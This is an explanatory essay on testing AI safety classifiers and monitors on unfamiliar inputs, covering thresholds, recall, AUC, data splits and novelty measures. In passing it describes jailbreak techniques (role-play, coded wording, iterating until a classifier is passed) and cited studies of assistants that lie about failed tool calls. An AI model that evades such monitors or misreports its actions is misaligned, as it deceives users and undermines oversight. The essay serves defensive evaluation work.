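# Testing AI safety classifiers on inputs unlike their training data

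## Safety classifiers and why a single test score can mislead

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation as safe or unsafe. Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents run these classifiers alongside the language model that writes the replies, because training that model to refuse harmful requests has not been reliable enough. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. When the classifier flags a message, the company can block the reply, send the conversation to a human reviewer or log it.

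Developers train a safety classifier on examples labelled by people or other models, then test it on labelled examples they held back. Scores on these tests are often nearly perfect, but they can fall sharply when the test examples come from a different source than the training data. Evaluators have therefore begun to group test inputs by how much they differ from that data and to score each group separately.

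### Guard models, probes and monitors

A guard model is a safety classifier that developers make by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one built at Meta. This model takes as input written guidelines listing the forbidden categories of content, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, and the conversation. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the classifier's score is the probability of "unsafe" as the first token of the output.

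Later guard models differ in their inputs and outputs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that classifies only the user's prompt, before any reply exists, and whose finer category labels are collapsed to safe or unsafe for public reporting. Qwen3Guard, one of the guard models compared in *SalamahBench* (2026), has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and can label a reply token by token as the language model generates it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic use an "exchange classifier" in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). It scores the growing reply together with the prompt, because a reply in coded language can look harmless on its own.

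Running a second language model over every message is expensive. A probe avoids most of the cost. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activations, and a probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained on those numbers. The simplest design that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe takes a weighted sum of the activations for each token and averages the sums over the text:

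f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is the list of weights learned in training, and n is the number of tokens. To produce a score, the probe adds a constant b to f and applies the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, though only someone with access to the model's internals can run it. Because f is an average over all tokens, twenty harmful tokens in a document of ten thousand barely change it.

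A monitor is any system that watches an AI's inputs, outputs or activations and raises flags, and it may combine several classifiers. Kramár and colleagues pair a probe with a language model prompted to judge the same message. The monitor passes messages with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to the language model, which takes more compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of classifiers. A flag from this probe triggers closer inspection rather than a refusal, so the developers can set a low threshold for flagging.

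Monitors can detect failures by the assistant as well as misuse by users. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies failures by the assistant, such as telling the user that a software call succeeded when it returned an error.

### From a score to a flag

A score becomes a decision through a threshold, usually written τ. The classifier flags the message if its score exceeds τ and lets it pass otherwise. For the probe above, the rule is:

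flag if σ(f + b) > τ

Changing the threshold τ changes which messages the classifier flags, without retraining. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. A message that scores 0.6 is flagged at 0.5 but not at 0.8.

Developers can set τ according to the false-alarm rate they are willing to tolerate, rather than choosing a round number. They run the classifier over conversations they presume harmless and raise τ until only a small, fixed share exceeds it. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their exchange classifier to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Feng and colleagues describe a threshold exceeded by 1% of safe conversations from the same source as the training data. The chosen rate holds for conversations like those used to set τ, but the same τ may produce far more false alarms, or fewer, on unfamiliar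 kinds of harmless conversations.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) points out that this tradeoff can be bad even for a classifier that ranks similar requests correctly. Suppose that on one topic a harmful request scores 0.9 and its harmless counterpart 0.7, while on another topic the scores are 0.6 and 0.3. The classifier ranks the requests correctly within each topic, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 0.6 also flags the harmless one at 0.7.

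### Recall, false positive rate and AUC

Suppose that an evaluator runs a classifier, at a fixed threshold, on 1,000 unsafe and 9,000 safe prompts and counts the results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 913 | 87 | 1,000 |
| Safe prompts | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the classifier flags, here 913 out of 1,000, or 91.3%. The false positive rate is the share of safe inputs that it wrongly flags, here 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. Each uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on the ratio of safe to unsafe inputs.

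A reviewer's workload does depend on that ratio. If one message in a thousand is unsafe, a million messages contain 1,000 unsafe ones and 999,000 safe ones. The classifier flags 913 of the unsafe messages and 9,990 of the safe ones, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by about eleven to one. This is why developers of deployed systems care about false positive rates well below 1%.

Unlike both of these measures, the AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a particular threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered, and the area under it equals the probability that a random unsafe input scores higher than a random safe one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three unsafe prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The unsafe prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 0.4 against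 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still be useless. If every unsafe prompt scores exactly 0.6, while 95% of safe prompts score lower and 5% score higher, the AUC is 0.95. But a developer who tolerates a false positive rate of only 1% has to set the threshold above 0.6, where recall is zero. Researchers often publish the AUC because they can compute it without choosing a threshold, but anyone who deploys the classifier has to choose one.

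### The random split and its near-twins

All these measures need test data. Developers usually get it through a random split, in which they shuffle the labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Inan and colleagues, for example, collected 13,997 labelled prompts and responses and split them at random in a ratio of three to one. A random split yields in-distribution test data, meaning data from the same source as the training data. If the examples are independent of one another, the score is a fair estimate of how the classifier will do on new data from that source.

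Examples in safety data are often not independent. Harmful prompts take a lot of work to write and label, so researchers create more examples from the ones they have by paraphrasing them, using templates, or sending the same question to many language models. The dataset in *Not Safe for All* (2026) contains five dialect paraphrases of each base prompt. In the data assembled for *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026), the same question can appear 16 times, once for each language model that answered it, and again for each attack technique.

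A little arithmetic shows what a random split does to such families. If each example lands in the training set with probability p, independently of the others, then a test example from a family of m members has at least one relative in the training set with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹

With a three-to-one split, p is 0.75, so there is a 75% chance that a test prompt's only paraphrase is in the training data. With a base prompt and five paraphrases, there is a 99.9% chance that a test prompt from the group has at least one of the other five in the training data. Almost every test item then has a close match that the classifier was trained on, along with its label. As Jeon and colleagues note, a classifier can score well on such a test by memorising which questions are harmful, without learning to recognise a harmful response.

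The problem affects machine learning generally. *Refnd* (2026), which studies sequence data outside AI safety, reports that a random split produced 1,494 test items that closely resembled training items and 231 that did not. The usual remedy is to split by family, keeping all variants of a question or prompt on the same side of the split, as Jeon and colleagues and *Not Safe for All* do.

Splitting by family removes near-duplicates, but the test and training prompts still come from the same collections and share authors, formatting and favourite topics. A classifier can use any of these as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to harm. If every email in a collection is harmless, for example, the classifier can learn to treat anything that looks like an email as harmless, and that rule fails when someone hides an attack in one. In *When Benchmarks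 Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a probe on datasets wholly absent from its training, and the probe's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912.

### One average over unlike parts

Even a test set that does contain unfamiliar prompts can hide a failure on them, because overall recall is an average. Divide the unsafe test prompts into strata, parts whose members have a similar degree or kind of novelty. Let nₖ be the number of unsafe prompts in stratum k, n the total, and Rₖ the recall within the stratum. The classifier flags nₖRₖ prompts in stratum k. Adding these up and dividing by n gives overall recall:

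R = Σₖ wₖRₖ, where wₖ = nₖ/n

The weight wₖ is the stratum's share of the unsafe test prompts. It depends on how the evaluator built the test set, not on the classifier.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 unsafe prompts in the table are familiar and 100 are unfamiliar, and the classifier flags 97% of the familiar ones and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. It catches 873 familiar prompts and 40 unfamiliar ones, or 913 in all, which gives the 91.3% calculated earlier. Of the 87 prompts it misses, 60 are unfamiliar, even though only a tenth of the unsafe prompts are.

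The mix of prompts may be different in use. If half of the harmful prompts in real traffic are unfamiliar, recall falls to 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 40% = 68.5%, even though the classifier and its threshold haven't changed. If a share u of the harmful prompts is unfamiliar, recall in this example is (97 − 57u)%, so each increase of 0.1 in u lowers recall by 5.7 percentage points. People who want to get past the classifier have a strong incentive to increase u, since they will repeat and share attacks that work.

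A reader also cannot work out the recall on each stratum from the average alone. A classifier with 91.3% recall on both strata has the same overall score, and so does one with 99% on familiar prompts and 22% on unfamiliar ones. The average is also a poor guide for developers trying to improve a classifier. Raising familiar recall from 97% to 99% adds 1.8 points to the overall score, as much as raising unfamiliar recall from 40% to 58%, and the familiar gain may well be easier to achieve.

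The overall false positive rate is likewise an average of the rates for each stratum, weighted by the stratum's share of the safe prompts. The AUC for the whole test set is not an average of the AUCs for each stratum, because it also compares unsafe prompts from one stratum with safe prompts from another.

An evaluator can report recall separately for each stratum, but must first decide what the inputs are new relative to, how to measure newness, and what to compare the results with. A guard model was trained on text first as a language model and again in safety fine-tuning, and its developers may have used another collection to set the threshold. A jailbreak can be absent from the fine-tuning data but common in the web pages used for the original training, so the evaluator has to name a reference set, which is the data used to judge whether an input is familiar or new.

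An input's stratum also depends on how its similarity to the training data is measured. A Swahili translation of a familiar English request shares hardly any words with the original but has the same meaning, so counting shared words and comparing meanings will put it in different strata.

A gap between 97% and 40% does not by itself show that novelty is the cause. The unfamiliar prompts may also be longer, more subtle or harder to label, in which case the proper comparison is with familiar prompts of equal difficulty. The evaluator also needs unfamiliar safe prompts. Feng and colleagues distinguish whether a prompt is safe from whether it is familiar, and a classifier that flags anything unfamiliar will have excellent recall on new attacks but will also block many harmless people who write in unusual ways.

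## What it means for an input to be new to a classifier

Researchers often call a prompt "out-of-distribution" as though this were a property of the prompt, like its length. They do not agree on what the term means, as *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) points out, and they apply it to inputs that are rare, that come from another domain or that someone wrote to fool a model. A workable definition has three parts: the input, a reference set to compare it with, and a description, meaning the features on which to compare them. An input is new if nothing in the reference set matches it under that description. In symbols, where R is the reference set and φ(x) is the description of the input x:

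x is new to R under φ if φ(x) ≠ φ(r) for every r in R

*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of image generators, describes each image as a list of concepts and defines an image as out-of-distribution if no training image has the same combination. A graded version of this definition measures novelty by the distance between descriptions instead of checking for an exact match.

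Changing any of the three parts can change whether an input counts as new. Suppose the reference set is English chats that include requests for a knock-knock joke. The same request written in Swahili is new if φ lists the words and familiar if φ captures the meaning. If φ lists the words but the reference set is the whole web, the Swahili request is familiar, because the web contains plenty of Swahili. The English request is familiar in all three cases.

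Feng and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili and ran a guard model on them, and it flagged none. Then they added a novelty score to the guard model's score. With a novelty score based on perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, the combined monitor flagged 10.9% of the same conversations. With one based on the distance between activations, it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the activation score's reference data lowered the rate on the same 500 to 7.6%.

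A description can also leave out what makes an input new. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. They described each image by the classifier's own internal features, and the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. A distance computed from those features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so its features did not capture the difference.

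Some methods call an input unusual when its probability density is low. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even unlimited data would not settle which inputs these methods should call unusual, because density depends on how the inputs are described. Suppose 0.2% of reference prompts have each length near 10 words, and 0.01% have each length near 1,000 words. By this count, a 10-word prompt is twenty times as typical as a 1,000-word prompt. If we instead count the prompts within 10% of each length, the band around 10 words is 2 words wide and holds 0.4% of the prompts, while the band around 1,000 is 200 words wide and holds 2%, so the long prompt is five times as typical. Both counts are correct, but the first measures length in words and the second measures the logarithm of length. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable reversible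 change of description can put the inputs in any order of typicality, even for someone who knows the true distribution perfectly. They recommend stating the assumptions behind the choice of description.

### Candidate reference sets

Whether an input is new to a guard model can be judged against the data from any stage of the model's training. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) treats the pretraining data, the data for later training and the test data as separate distributions.

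The last and smallest stage is training on labelled safety data. Feng and colleagues used 85,164 labelled conversations, few enough to search thoroughly. This is the only stage in which conversations are directly labelled as safe or unsafe.

Before that, the language model goes through instruction tuning, which teaches it to answer requests and often includes safety examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used an openly published mixture of 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 were safety examples from collections such as WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. If a developer builds a guard model on a language model trained this way and tests it on WildJailbreak prompts, the source is not new to the model, even if the developer's own labelled data contains no WildJailbreak prompts.

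The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Tice and colleagues pretrained on 500 billion tokens. A broad keyword filter for text about AI systems and menacing non-human intelligences flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data.

### Is anything new to a model that has read the web?

If "new" means unlike the pretraining text, hardly anything in a public test is new. People post jailbreaks on forums, researchers publish papers about them, and novelists have long written about deceitful machines. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that true out-of-distribution data is hard to define for models pretrained on this scale. To get a clear case, the study trained a small model from scratch on simple stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain no typos, and then tested it on stories with typos. The typos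 were new to that model, but the model is very different from a guard model.

The objection has proved correct in image recognition. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, recognises objects in sketches and paintings much better than older models trained mainly on photographs. An earlier study found that CLIP still did well after near-copies of the test images were removed from its training data, which suggested real generalisation. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the cleaned training set still consisted of sketches, paintings and similar images. When CLIP was trained on a filtered set of 57 million natural images, it did much worse on sketches and paintings. The paper distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contains copies of test items, from domain contamination,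 where it contains other items of the same kind. By the same logic, deleting the test's jailbreaks from a classifier's training set does not make jailbreaks new to it.

Feng and colleagues accept that their test conversations are not new relative to the pretraining data, but they argue that guard models learn which behaviour is benign and which is harmful mainly after pretraining. A language model may have read many stories about lying assistants without anyone labelling the lies "unsafe". They therefore exclude certain kinds of misbehaviour only from the later training data, and point out that their guard models often miss those kinds.

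This is good evidence when the guard model fails, because if it misses behaviour that the pretraining text described, exposure in pretraining was not enough. It is much weaker evidence when the model succeeds, because a correct flag on an unlabelled kind of misbehaviour could come from the labelled examples or from pretraining. The objection therefore mainly casts doubt on good scores on supposedly new inputs.

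Other experiments suggest that pretraining contributes something. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models, which have had only pretraining. In four model families, the probes kept a similar AUC on two successors of the base model, one of them an instruction-tuned chat model. A linear probe can work only if the activations already separate the two classes to some extent, so part of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests seems to exist before instruction tuning. However, the probes still needed labelled examples, and on an independent set of prompts they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. I read these results as showing at most that pretraining supplies useful features and labelled data determines which of them the classifier uses.

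 Such a division of labour fits a weaker form of Feng and colleagues' reply, in which labels matter most but pretraining still matters.

Tice and colleagues used a design that could test the reply. They pretrained four models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and gave all four identical post-training. Pretraining still affected behaviour afterwards. The standard model chose the misaligned action in 34% of test scenarios, against 9% for a model whose pretraining text included many extra documents about well-behaved AI. However, extra documents about misbehaving AI also left the post-trained model somewhat better behaved than the standard one. The experiment measured only how the models act, so it doesn't show whether a classifier built on them would recognise misbehaviour.

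To test that, researchers could pretrain one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text minus everything about, say, assistants that lie about errors. They would fine-tune both into guard models on identical labelled data with no examples of such lies, then compare recall on the lies at the same false positive rate. Equal recall would support Feng and colleagues for that kind of misbehaviour, and lower recall in the filtered model would show that pretraining on that text had helped. The filter would have to remove the whole domain, as in the CLIP experiment. The test would take considerable computation, since each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. But they got most of the benefit by changing only the last tenth of base training, so a version that needs less computation may be possible.

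### Respects in which an input can be new

Once the evaluator has fixed the reference set, the description determines which kind of novelty they are examining. The table gives an example of each main kind.

| Respect | In the reference set | New input |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "How do I open a locked car?" | "My keys are on the seat and the doors won't budge. What now?" |
| Language | Chats in English | The same chats in Swahili |
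| Length | Prompts of a few sentences | A request inside a hundred-page document |
| Format | Plain messages from a user | A log of an agent's actions |
| Topic | Questions about weapons | Questions about election fraud |
| Attack technique | Requests framed as role-play | Requests in a letter-substitution code |
| Date | Prompts written before July | Prompts written in July |
| The AI's behaviour | Replies that give dangerous instructions | Replies that lie about an error |

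Kramár and colleagues identify the move from short to long inputs as especially hard for existing probe designs, although length is unrelated to harm. Format covers several properties. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier's input by six of them: whose conduct the classifier must judge, how the parties interact, which agents take part, how much context the classifier sees, which policy applies and how the text is laid out. An input counts as unseen if it differs from the training data in any of these. For example, an attempt to leak protected data might appear as a user's request, one step in an agent's log, or a message from one agent to another.

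*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into the exploit, which is the wording that gets around a model's training, and the payload, which is the harmful request. Either can be new without the other. For example, an attacker may use a familiar role-play script to ask about an unfamiliar topic, or write a familiar request in an unfamiliar code.

Date differs from the other ways an input can be new because it is not a property of the text. If someone pastes a jailbreak from 2023 into a chatbot today, the prompt is new only by date. A message sent after the training data was collected cannot itself be in that data, but an older copy of it may well be.

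The AI's behaviour can be new even when the user's message is ordinary. Feng and colleagues therefore separate test sets with unfamiliar prompts from those that pair familiar kinds of prompts with unfamiliar replies. A classifier that reads only prompts cannot detect unfamiliar replies.

Inputs can also combine familiar elements in a new way. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* calls an input compositionally out-of-distribution if every concept in it occurs in the training data but the combination does not. For example, a reference set might contain Swahili chats and role-play jailbreaks, but no role-play jailbreak in Swahili. Such gaps are unavoidable. If each of the eight respects in the table had only ten possible values, there would be 100 million combinations, and 85,164 training conversations could cover less than 0.1% of them. As descriptions become more detailed, the share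 of inputs that count as new rises from none to all, so the evaluator has to choose a level of detail useful for the question at hand.

### Difficulty, rarity, attacks and changed rules

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* shows that how new an input is to a classifier is only loosely connected to how hard it is to classify. The paper trained text classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, and separately measured how well perplexity told the two datasets apart. For SST-2, which contains film reviews, and Yelp, which contains reviews of businesses, the classifier decides whether a review is positive. For SNLI and RTE, which contain pairs of sentences, it decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

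| Trained on | Tested on | AUC for telling the datasets apart | Accuracy on familiar dataset | Accuracy on new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.987 | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 90.1% | 67.5% |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.812 | 75.1% | 82.0% |

Yelp reviews were the easiest to recognise as new, and accuracy on them rose slightly. RTE was a little harder to recognise as new, and accuracy on it fell by 22.6 points. When the classifier was trained on RTE and tested on SNLI instead, accuracy rose by 6.9 points, probably because the SNLI examples are easier. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for radar images, where a dataset's distance from the training data was a poor guide to how well the classifier handled it. Familiar inputs can also be hard. It may be unclear whether a question about household chemicals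 reflects curiosity or planning for an attack, however many such questions the classifier has seen. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign of novelty, because a classifier can be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous input and confidently wrong about an unfamiliar one.

A topic that comes up twice in 85,000 training conversations is rare but not new. Conversely, a new jailbreak can become common within days if it works and people share it.

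Many attackers copy an old jailbreak, while someone who writes in a language unfamiliar to the classifier, such as Swahili, may be innocent. An attacker can also make small changes to a familiar prompt until one version gets past the classifier, and that version may still be close to the training data by any reasonable description. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector in this way, so their dataset measures how attacks drift over time, and a targeted attacker may change them faster.

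A classifier can fail on a familiar input because the correct label has changed. Suppose a company allows its chatbot to discuss drug doses and then forbids it. A question that developers labelled safe under the old policy is now unsafe, and the classifier gets it wrong even though that exact question is in its training data. Piet and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the mix of prompts may change over time but the correct label for a given prompt does not. Developers can fix such errors by relabelling the old data, but not by collecting unfamiliar prompts.

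Some classifiers, such as Llama Guard, read the rules along with the conversation. The rules are then part of the input, so a new rule makes the input new in the ordinary sense. Pham and colleagues treat such inputs as new and call them "policy-unseen".

### Surface and harm

A simple way to organise all this is to ask whether the surface of an input is new and whether the kind of harm is new. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* makes a similar division between background features, which are unrelated to the label, and semantic features, which help determine it. Going from film reviews to book reviews changes the background, since "movie" becomes "book" while "best" remains a sign of praise. With the labelled safety data as the reference set, the four combinations look like this:

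| | Familiar kind of harm, or none | New kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar surface** | A paraphrase of a harmful request in the labelled data | An everyday question that the assistant answers with extreme flattery and careless advice |
| **New surface** | A harmless chat translated into Swahili | An assistant that claims a failed tool call succeeded |

The paraphrase belongs in the top left only if the description ignores exact wording, and it moves down a row if the description lists words. Listing words is useful for checking a classifier that may have memorised phrases, but most evaluators would want to count the paraphrase as familiar.

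The Swahili chat is new in its surface form. Feng and colleagues' guard model correctly passed all 500 such harmless chats, but this does not show that it understood them, because a classifier that passes everything it cannot read would also have a false positive rate of zero. Distinguishing the two would require testing on harmful conversations in Swahili.

A tool call is a request from the assistant to another program, for instance to create a playlist. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the program returns an error and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. Where this example belongs depends on the reference set. They introduce the idea with training data in which tool calls always succeed and are always labelled "safe". The surface is then familiar, and the classifier may have learned that tool calls are harmless. But when they sort their test sets, they group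 this one with those that have unfamiliar prompts, which places it in the bottom right, where both the surface and the harm are new. Their guard model flagged fewer than 1% of these conversations, but that figure alone cannot show whether the new surface or the new harm was responsible. Adding harmless conversations with tool calls to the labelled data, including some in which the assistant reports an error honestly, would make the surface familiar, but the lie would still be new.

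A safety classifier has a correct label for a new kind of harm, "unsafe", unlike the image classifier that has no label for dogs. Whether it applies that label depends on how far it generalises from labelled examples of other harms.

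## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

To find out how far a classifier generalises, an evaluator needs to measure how far each test input lies from the classifier's training data. The result is the input's novelty score, and a higher score means a less familiar input. The seven measures below differ in what they compare (exact words, meanings or a model's internal activations) and in how much computation they take. All of them require the training data or a model fitted on it. Outsiders usually have neither for a commercial guard model, so they have to use indirect methods, such as testing the model on prompts written after its release.

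### Shared word sequences

The simplest check looks for copied text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The evaluator indexes every n-gram in the training data and works out what share of the test input's n-grams appears there:

overlap(x) = (n-grams in x that occur in the training data) / (all n-grams in x)

The novelty score is one minus the overlap. Suppose the training data consists of the prompt "how do I open a locked car without a key", and the test prompt has "van" in place of "car". Nine of the test prompt's ten words occur in the training data, as do five of its eight three-word sequences and two of its six five-word sequences, but its only ten-word sequence does not. The overlap is therefore 90% for n = 1, 63% for n = 3, 33% for n = 5 and 0% for n = 10.

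Short word sequences match by chance, since most English texts share phrases like "how do I", so evaluators looking for copies use long ones. OpenAI used sequences of 13 words for GPT-3. Index lookups are fast, so this check is practical even for very large collections of text.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, measured how much the training data for a guard model for AI agents overlapped with its test data. For each action an agent plans, the model outputs an instruction to proceed, revise the plan or refuse. They built the training data from 5,288 agent tasks and tested the model on two public benchmarks, Agent Security Bench and AgentHarm. They compared sequences of 1 to 13 words in the training text with those in six groups of benchmark tasks and tool descriptions. Short sequences overlapped, but at ten words the overlap was 0%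 in every group. They concluded that their results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation.

The audit supports only the conclusion that the training data contains no ten-word passage from the benchmark text Sun and colleagues checked. The six groups leave out the stock phrases used to insert an attacker's instruction into a task, although both the training data and one of the benchmarks use such phrases. Sun and colleagues also had a language model merge and rewrite tasks before training. If an original task resembled a benchmark task, the rewriting would probably have broken up any long sequence of words the two shared.

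Rewording can hide much of the overlap between test questions and training data, as an older experiment shows. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reword the test questions of three benchmarks, then trained small language models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals (*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*). The models are long out of date, but the result still matters for anyone who uses overlap to measure how far an input lies from the training data.

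| Benchmark | Score before | Score after training on reworded test questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.0 | 81.1 |

A ten-word overlap check found none of the reworded questions. The procedure partly ensured this result by discarding any rewording that an overlap check could detect and trying again. The more important result is that the models gained 31 to 67 points from these questions, even though they shared no long word sequence with the test. Zero overlap therefore does not show that a test item is new in any way that affects the score.

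Such rewordings also get into training data by accident. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model. Developers of guard models also use language models to write training examples, so their training data may contain reworded test examples too.

Overlap can also make a new input look familiar. If the training data contains a 300-word role-play script, a test prompt that puts an unfamiliar request inside the same script will have an overlap close to 100%. Prompts shorter than ten words have no score, because they contain no ten-word sequence.

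### The nearest training example

A measure based on meaning can recognise a paraphrase. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how well the directions of two vectors a and b agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The evaluator embeds the test input x and every example r in the reference set R, and keeps the highest similarity:

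s(x) = max cos(φ(x), φ(r)) over all r in R

The novelty score is 1 − s(x). We use the maximum similarity in s(x) rather than the average because a copy of one training prompt is familiar even if it is unlike all the others. Comparing 1,000 test prompts with 85,164 training conversations, using vectors of 1,024 numbers, takes about 87 billion multiplications, which a GPU finishes in seconds.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, computed this score for images and found that it predicted CLIP's accuracy. CLIP correctly classified 35% of test sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate in the training data. But accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers removed the training images most similar to the test sketches and retrained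 CLIP, so close neighbours explained little of its accuracy.

A likely reason is the domain contamination discussed in the previous section, since many other sketches remained in the training data. A jailbreak can likewise be far from each training prompt but use a general technique that is common among them.

The score also depends on the embedding model. Yang and colleagues compared two models on pairs of exam questions. Half the pairs were a question and its rewording or Chinese translation, and half were random. Pairs with a similarity above 0.5 counted as matches. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of true matches found with the share of reported matches that are true. It runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

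| Subject | Reworded in English: Multi-QA model | Reworded in English: multilingual model | Translated: Multi-QA model | Translated: multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.179 | 0.939 |
| Sociology | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| US history | 0.805 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.985 |

The Multi-QA model was almost useless on translations. The multilingual model handled translations well but failed on English rewordings of history questions, so training on more languages did not make it better on every kind of input.

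No single similarity threshold worked for every subject. A threshold of 0.8 suited algebra, where even unrelated questions look alike, but missed reworded questions in sociology. At 0.4, many unrelated algebra questions counted as matches. A similarity of 0.7 could likewise indicate a near-copy on one safety topic and an ordinary pair of prompts on another.

One remedy is to let the required similarity vary with how densely the reference prompts are packed. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that learns only from safe prompts. For one of its features, the filter draws the smallest ball around each reference prompt that contains its k nearest neighbours, and a test prompt inside any of these balls counts as typical. The balls are small where reference prompts are dense and large where they are sparse. Two other features use balls around the test prompts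 instead, with sizes set by the rest of the test batch. A prompt's score can therefore change with the other prompts in its batch, which is inconvenient for an evaluator who wants to sort prompts into fixed strata.

Because an embedding summarises a whole text, one harmful sentence in a long document may barely change it. Two requests on the same topic can also have similar embeddings even if only one is harmful, such as a question about spotting forged passports and one about making them. High similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that an input should have the same label as its nearest training example.

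### Mahalanobis distance

Instead of comparing an input with every training example, the evaluator can summarise the examples by their average position and their spread. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average, taking into account that the data varies more in some directions than in others:

D(x) = √[(φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)]

Here φ(x) is the input's vector and μ is the mean of the reference vectors. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the vector varies and which numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives differences less weight in directions where the reference vectors vary more.

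Take vectors of two uncorrelated numbers with variances 9 and 1, centred at the origin. The formula becomes D = √(x₁²/9 + x₂²/1).

| Point | Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 6 | 2 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The point (6, 0) is farther from the centre than (0, 4) by ordinary distance, but (0, 4) is more unusual relative to the spread of the data. The standard deviation is 3 in the first direction and 1 in the second, so (6, 0) is two standard deviations from the centre and (0, 4) is four.

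The correction can make a large difference. Ganguly and colleagues computed both distances for the same embeddings of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. Ordinary distance from the centre separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance with an AUC of 0.944.

The vectors can also be the guard model's activations. Feng and colleagues used those from the last layer at the last token, which detected more misbehaviour than averaging over tokens or using the model before safety training. They computed μ and Σ from safe training conversations alone, which makes sense for a monitor. But an evaluator who uses the same method to build strata will get a score that mixes novelty with harm, because a harmful request can be common in the training data and still lie far from the safe examples. To measure novelty alone, the reference set should include the unsafe training examples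 too.

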